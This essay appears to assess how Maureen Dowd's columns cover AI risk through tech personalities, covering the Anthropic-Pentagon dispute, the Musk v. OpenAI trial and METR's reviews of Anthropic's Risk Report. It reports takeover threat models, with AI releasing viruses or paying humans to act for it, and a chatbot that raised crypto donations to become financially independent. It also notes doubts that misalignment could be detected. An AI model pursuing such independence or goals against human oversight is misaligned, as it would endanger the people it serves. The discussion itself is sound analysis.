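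She writes that they think an AI could release a lethal virus, deploy a robot army or pay humans to act for it. To support the last idea, she repeats their story of a model that somebody connected to X, where it asked for donations to become financially independent and ended up with more than $51 million in cryptocurrency. The story is true but less alarming than it sounds, because most of the money came from a jump in the price of a joke coin and the model's human creator controlled the wallet. The episode shows that people will give money to a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can yet spend the money freely.

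In the column, Soares gives only a sentence or two to the most important step in the book's argument. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue once it is much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think a wrong goal is almost certain, and that a machine pursuing it would use up the resources people need to live. A reader who doubts that training goes so badly wrong can accept everything about dragons and viruses and still reject the conclusion.

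"An Armageddon is coming," Dowd writes in her own voice, and AI will turn on people "inadvertently or nonchalantly". Accidental or indifferent harm is a better account of the risk than the Terminator, but the certainty she expresses is new. Nobody in the column argues the other side, whereas in 2014 she gave Lanier room to disagree.

Yudkowsky and Soares want international treaties like those meant to prevent nuclear war, and say nations must be willing to enforce them, "even if that involves air-striking a data center". Dowd reports this without backing it, and says only that "derailing the high-speed AI train seems far-fetched", given the billions at stake and a president who is cosy with the industry. This is a judgement about politics. She never says whether she would want such a treaty if she could have it, though someone who really expects Armageddon ought to have a view on that.

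Soares had just been lobbying in Congress, where he found some lawmakers sympathetic but none willing to show it. They feared that it "looks a little too crazy", he said, and Silicon Valley had more than $200 million in political funds to use against its opponents. This column connects Dowd's interests in power and AI better than the Stargate column does, because she can point to a specific effect of the money.

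### Sellouts, and one exception

Dowd's verdict on the industry hardened again in February 2026. In *Many close to AI's recent developments are leaving* (Dowd, 2026), she calls the "tech gods" who once had good intentions "the biggest sellouts of all time". Her main examples are Musk and Altman. She writes that she interviewed Musk "when he still cared about AI safety". People had since used his company's image generator to remove women's clothes in pictures. Altman had welcomed erotica on ChatGPT, and Brockman had given $25 million to Trump's side, with another $25 million on its way to a group that fights politicians who favour regulating AI.

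The column covers a series of departures from AI companies. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the "world is in peril," and planned to study poetry in England. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she no longer believed it wanted her to work on her two fears, a technology that manipulates people who use it for free and one that benefits only those who can pay. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, after she objected to its plans for erotica. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied.

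Dowd calls the three Paul Reveres, but their warnings differed. Sharma was worried about AI, bioweapons and several other crises, Hitzig about manipulation and fairness, and Beiermeister about children and pornography. As Dowd reports them, none of the complaints is about machines escaping control. The fourth person she cites, Matt Shumer, wrote in a viral post that AI could now do the technical part of his job while he went away for four hours. He runs two small technology companies, so he had some stake in the claim, although AI agents have since become able to do much longer tasks.

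In the same column Dowd calls Dario Amodei "the most responsible tech executive in acknowledging the awesome, hair-curling power of AI". She is praising his candour, but her own reporting gives reasons to be careful with that praise. The founders of OpenAI were also candid about the danger when she met them in 2016, and so was Musk. Sharma had resigned from Amodei's company, Anthropic, writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Dowd quotes this line without asking what it implies about the company. She also notes in brackets that Claude had reportedly helped the American military capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

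Two weeks later Amodei gave her better evidence. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Tech-authoritarian gaslighting*, a post on Exasperated Alien, a blog hostile to the administration, recounts how Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded "all lawful uses" and threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for companies such as Huawei. Anthropic refused. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dates Trump and Hegseth's action against the company to 27 February. Hegseth also banned a product that his own department relied on heavily, according to Krugman's *The Plot Against Intelligence, Human and Artificial*. Because Amodei's refusal brought these penalties, it is stronger evidence of his sincerity than any essay.

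Dowd (2026), in *Real Despots Hijack Artificial Intelligence*, presents the fight as a problem of growing up. She writes that AI "is a teenager now" and that, unfortunately, Hegseth is one too. She had been making this comparison since January 2023, when she called AI a toddler. By May it was "hurtling toward the rebellious teenage years", and in December she was waiting for it to hit puberty. Amodei had also used the image in the title of his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". The comparison is memorable but too reassuring, because most teenagers settle down without anybody having to work out how, while a system with the wrong goals has no reason to grow out of them.

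Truthdig's *Pete Hegseth Wants the Keys to the AI Doomsday Machine* presents a choice between letting Hegseth use AI however he wants and preventing surveillance and unsupervised killing. That framing makes the choice easy, but even a wiser defence secretary could ask why a private company should decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. Part of the answer is in a passage Dowd quotes from Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could produce "a complete list of anyone who disagrees with the government". Lawmakers who allowed officials to collect each piece of information separately probably never imagined such a list. That is a good reason for Congress to write a limit into law rather than rely on a clause in one company's contract, which protects nobody if a competitor will sign without it.

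The dispute put Dowd on the side of Amodei, a tech executive, against the government, after years of complaining that the government didn't restrain such executives. These positions are consistent because she distrusts anyone who might hold this much power unchecked, and Amodei was at least asking for a check on how others used his product. She still keeps some distance from Anthropic. The company had hired an Oxford-educated philosopher to teach Claude right from wrong and had given it a written constitution. Dowd's comment is "(Good luck!)", although this is close to what she asked for in 2023, when she wanted people from the humanities to help sort AI out.

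### Back to the humanities

Three years after her lament for the English major, Dowd found technology executives agreeing with her. *What AI Kant do*, published in May 2026, quotes Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic and a literature graduate, who says that studying the humanities will be "more important than ever" because the models are already very good at science and mathematics. Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, would concentrate on teaching a small child emotional skills, and expects stand-up comedy to be the last job AI takes. Rob Reich, who teaches the ethics of technology at Stanford, told Dowd that enrolment in computer science there had recently fallen for the first time in 20 years.

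Students who leave computer science don't necessarily switch to the humanities, though. Dowd acknowledges that some of her academic friends doubt the trend is real, since humanities departments are still shrinking, and she cites a Texas study that ranked the liberal arts last among undergraduate programmes for paying off after college. Executives can praise poetry without hiring anyone who studied it, so their statements about hiring are weaker evidence than their actual hires.

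She also lists empathy among the things AI can't do "yet", although only months earlier she had found Grok's companions "excellent at flattering, and faking empathy". The two statements are compatible if real empathy requires feeling. But many customers and employers may be content with fake empathy, in which case humanities graduates would have less of an advantage than Daniela Amodei suggests. Wieseltier, whom Dowd quotes again in *What A.I. Kant Do*, has a better argument that doesn't depend on the job market. He says that technology has taught people to mistake information for knowledge ("Press a button, you got your answer") and has left them without patience for anything obscure. If he is right, reading hard books is worthwhile whether or not employers pay for it.

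### What she would do about it

Dowd is much clearer about whom to distrust than about which laws to pass. She plainly wants a kill switch, stronger safeguards and more education in the humanities. She also wants Congress to regulate AI, and says it has failed because most of its members are "completely befuddled" and the industry has money to spend against the rest. She probably came closest to taking a side on a particular measure when she approved of Congress dropping the ban on state AI laws. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed the treaty and the air strikes, and the limits on military use came from Anthropic, though she obviously sympathizes with those limits.

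Her kill switch would need detailed laws specifying which systems must have one, who may order its use, and how inspectors could tell that it works, since a machine might be clever enough to hide a faulty switch.

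## Does telling AI risk through personalities inform or mislead?

Personality-driven framing explains AI risk through the characters, motives and quarrels of the people who build AI. Dowd mostly uses this framing without defending it, but her columns contain material for a good defense. In February 2026 she quoted Matt Shumer's observation that "a remarkably small number of people" are shaping the future, a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies. These people decide what to train, what to test and when to release it. Where outside rules are weak, their ambitions and grudges affect those decisions, so an executive's vanity is a safety hazard.

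The industry's history partly supports this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all founded at least partly because someone decided that the people already building AI couldn't be trusted with it. Each new company then added to the competition its founders said they feared.

It is hard to know whether other people in the same jobs would have acted differently. If investors and rivals would push anyone into the same choices, the personalities explain little about them. Dowd needs examples in which someone's character changed a decision.

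### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, produced at least one example of personality affecting an AI company. According to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, Musk's colleagues at OpenAI feared in 2017 that he "could become a dictator" and wrote to him under the heading "honest thoughts". He answered "I've had enough" and left after they refused him more control. His colleagues knew him well and shared his fear of AI, but they still treated his character as a danger and acted on it. A less domineering co-founder might have stayed, and OpenAI might look different today.

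Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, quotes a September 2017 entry from the private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, Brockman wrote that if it became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". A year earlier, Sutskever had told Dowd that the founders weren't out to enrich themselves. Brockman's notes don't prove that he had settled on a plan, but he wrote them for himself at the time, so they are better evidence of motive than anything the founders told an interviewer.

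Musk gave $38 million, but Dowd repeated a figure of $100 million, which points to a constant risk of her method. Powerful people tend to give flattering accounts of themselves, and a columnist has no legal power to obtain their bank records.

Musk lost on 18 May, when the jurors unanimously found after two hours that he had missed the deadline for suing set by the statute of limitations. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the verdict form covered only the deadline, so the jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had unlawfully enriched themselves. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the finding and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

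Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he insists that Altman and Brockman stole a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He is right that the jury didn't clear them, but OpenAI disputed much more than the date. Its lawyers argued that he had donated without conditions, and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure if he could keep control.

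After three weeks of testimony about who had betrayed whom, a deadline decided the case. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told Axios that the case left open how much freedom a non-profit has to restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Sam Brunson, a law professor, told Roytburg that donors generally can't sue when a charity changes course, unless somebody lied to them when they gave. These two points matter more than Altman's text messages to anyone who wants to know whether a promise to build AI for humanity can bind a company, but they got less attention. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, included a *WIRED* article on the fancy cushions people brought to sit on in its suggested reading, and compared the trial to a soap opera.

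One of the judge's rulings before the trial suggests a sensible rule for journalists, which is to include personal details only when they bear on decisions about AI. She barred OpenAI from asking Musk about his alleged ketamine use because the company hadn't tied the drug to any specific decision about OpenAI. She allowed questions about his trip to the 2017 Burning Man festival, where OpenAI's lawyers said important conversations had taken place. By that standard, an account of AI risk should include the "dictator" email and Musk's hiring of Sutskever away from Google, but not Dowd's joke about a Musk fragrance.

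### What the critics object to

Some critics are writing about Dowd herself. *Maureen Dowd: Patron Saint of Smug, Shallow Journalism*, in the conservative magazine *The American Spectator*, accuses her of turning complex issues into "childish punchlines", citing, among other examples, her column on the "lost boys", the young staff Musk brought into government. The article is mostly about her political columns, hardly mentions AI, and offers rather little argument. A better example than any it gives is Dowd's 2016 column "Donald the Dove, Hillary the Hawk", which relied partly on Trump's supposed opposition to the invasion of Iraq. Reporters had already established that he supported it. Dowd had paid close attention to Trump but misjudged his foreign policy, which the political scientist Daniel Drezner described two years later as clearly hawkish.

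Dowd would argue that character is often a better guide than stated policies. That argument is somewhat persuasive in AI. Somebody who studied OpenAI's founding promises in 2016 would have learned less about its future than somebody who saw Brockman's notes a year later. But those notes concerned a particular decision, and a columnist's general impression of a man is much weaker evidence.

Other critics object to this kind of coverage without mentioning Dowd. The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side* calls the feud "a grating and relatively minor plot point". It argues that both men want the same things, mainly more data centres and less interference from voters, and that the quarrel distracts people from this. It quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote that nothing about the trial would change "the imperial drive of these companies". It also gives figures that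 a profile of either man would probably leave out. In 2025, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft spent $47.1 million on lobbying in Washington, and local opposition blocked or stalled nearly 50 data centre projects worth at least $156 billion. The residents who have slowed the industry down at planning meetings hardly appear in a story about two billionaires.

That is a good reason to write about more than the feud, but the feud still matters. People with similar interests can make different decisions, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A rivalry can also make the shared problem worse, since each company has a reason to hurry if it thinks the other will get there first. The objection is only partly fair to Dowd, who reported Brockman's political donations in the same column in which she called his industry a pack of sellouts.

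Berninger (2018) made an earlier version of this complaint in *NYTimes*, an email to a technology mailing list about Metz's article on Musk and Zuckerberg. He pointed out that both men expected computers to surpass humans, and said the real debate was over whether this would ever happen. Berninger was confident that it wouldn't, and that confidence looks less justified every year. But he was right that a quarrel between two famous men can make a question seem to have only two answers. Dowd's 2014 column, which included Lanier, avoided this problem better than her 2025 column on extinction did.

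The technology writer Brian Merchant worries instead about who gains from the fear. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) argues that stories about AI exterminating humanity leave Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy admitted inventing the term "artificial intelligence" because he needed money for a summer study in 1956. Fear can help companies sell AI because a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and its makers can present themselves as the only people fit to handle it.

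Merchant isn't writing about Dowd, but his criticism applies to the names she uses to mock tech executives. When she calls them "tech gods" and "lords of the cloud," she inflates them by accepting their own estimate of their power.

Still, a claim isn't false just because a company profits from it. McCarthy needed the money, but the machines were still built. Yudkowsky and Soares, who make the most extreme claims about extinction, have no AI to sell and want governments to stop the companies. Merchant's argument does support checking the companies' warnings against outside evidence, which interviews with their executives can't provide.

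### What one column contains

Dowd's column of 17 February 2026, on the departures from AI companies, allows a small test of the complaint that she writes about people instead of policy. The first six of its 29 paragraphs are about the Trump administration and don't mention AI. The table sorts the other 23 by their main claim.

| Main claim | Paragraphs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 11 | OpenAI dismisses Ryan Beiermeister |
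| Motives and character | 7 | The "tech gods" sold out for billions |
| Policy | 2 | Musk's 2017 view that elites shouldn't control the algorithms |
| How AI works or what it can do | 2 | Shumer leaves an AI to work alone for four hours |
| None of these | 1 | The closing advice to worry |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. The paragraph with Musk's view of the algorithms also says that he "still cared" about safety then, which is a claim about motive. The paragraph on Brockman's donations could count as policy because some of the money is for fighting politicians who want to regulate AI. A generous reader might move four paragraphs into the policy and technology rows, but those rows would still hold only about a third of the 23 paragraphs.

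The column reports more events than motives, so calling it armchair psychology would be unfair. But all 11 events are things that people in the industry said, did or suffered, and none is a model test, a court ruling or a vote. Neither of the two policy paragraphs names a law or a bill, and the second, on Beiermeister's worries about child-exploitation content, is about a company's safeguards rather than government rules. Someone who read only this column would learn that several insiders were frightened or disgusted, but very little about whether their reactions were justified.

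One column is a tiny sample, and this one was about resignations, which are bound to involve people. Her column on Yudkowsky and Soares would probably score higher on how AI works. An 800-word opinion column also can't do the job of a technical report. The count matters mainly for readers who get most of their knowledge of AI from columns like hers.

### Is good character evidence of safety?

In that column, Dowd praised Dario Amodei for his candour but didn't say that Anthropic's models were safe. A reader could easily take the praise to mean that they were, because a story with villains encourages people to look for a hero.

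Eight months later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. The company had said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They also found the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

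If the risk was low because the models were limited, Amodei's character is less reassuring, since a reckless company with equally limited models would have been nearly as safe in this respect. Any comfort from those limits will also be short-lived, because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable.

Character did make some difference. Anthropic let METR's reviewers read its internal report and redacted nothing from their review, though it had the right to redact or veto it. A more secretive company could have kept the criticism from the public. Honest executives help outsiders find out how dangerous a system is, but their honesty doesn't make the system less dangerous.

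Honest people can also miss problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses, involving chemical and biological weapons.

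Openness has commercial limits too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That may be a responsible reason, but a company protecting its lead would say the same, and Amodei's reputation doesn't help much in telling which it is.

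Amodei had already defended his record in public by then. In October the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt the company. In his reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei admitted some mistakes but argued that Anthropic had done more for safety at real cost to its business, such as supporting a California AI law and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. Like his refusal of the Pentagon's terms, these steps are good evidence that he is sincere. But sincerity can't replace a commitment, and one item on Calvin's list was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever is running the company, so the character of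 its executives matters more than it did under the old rule.
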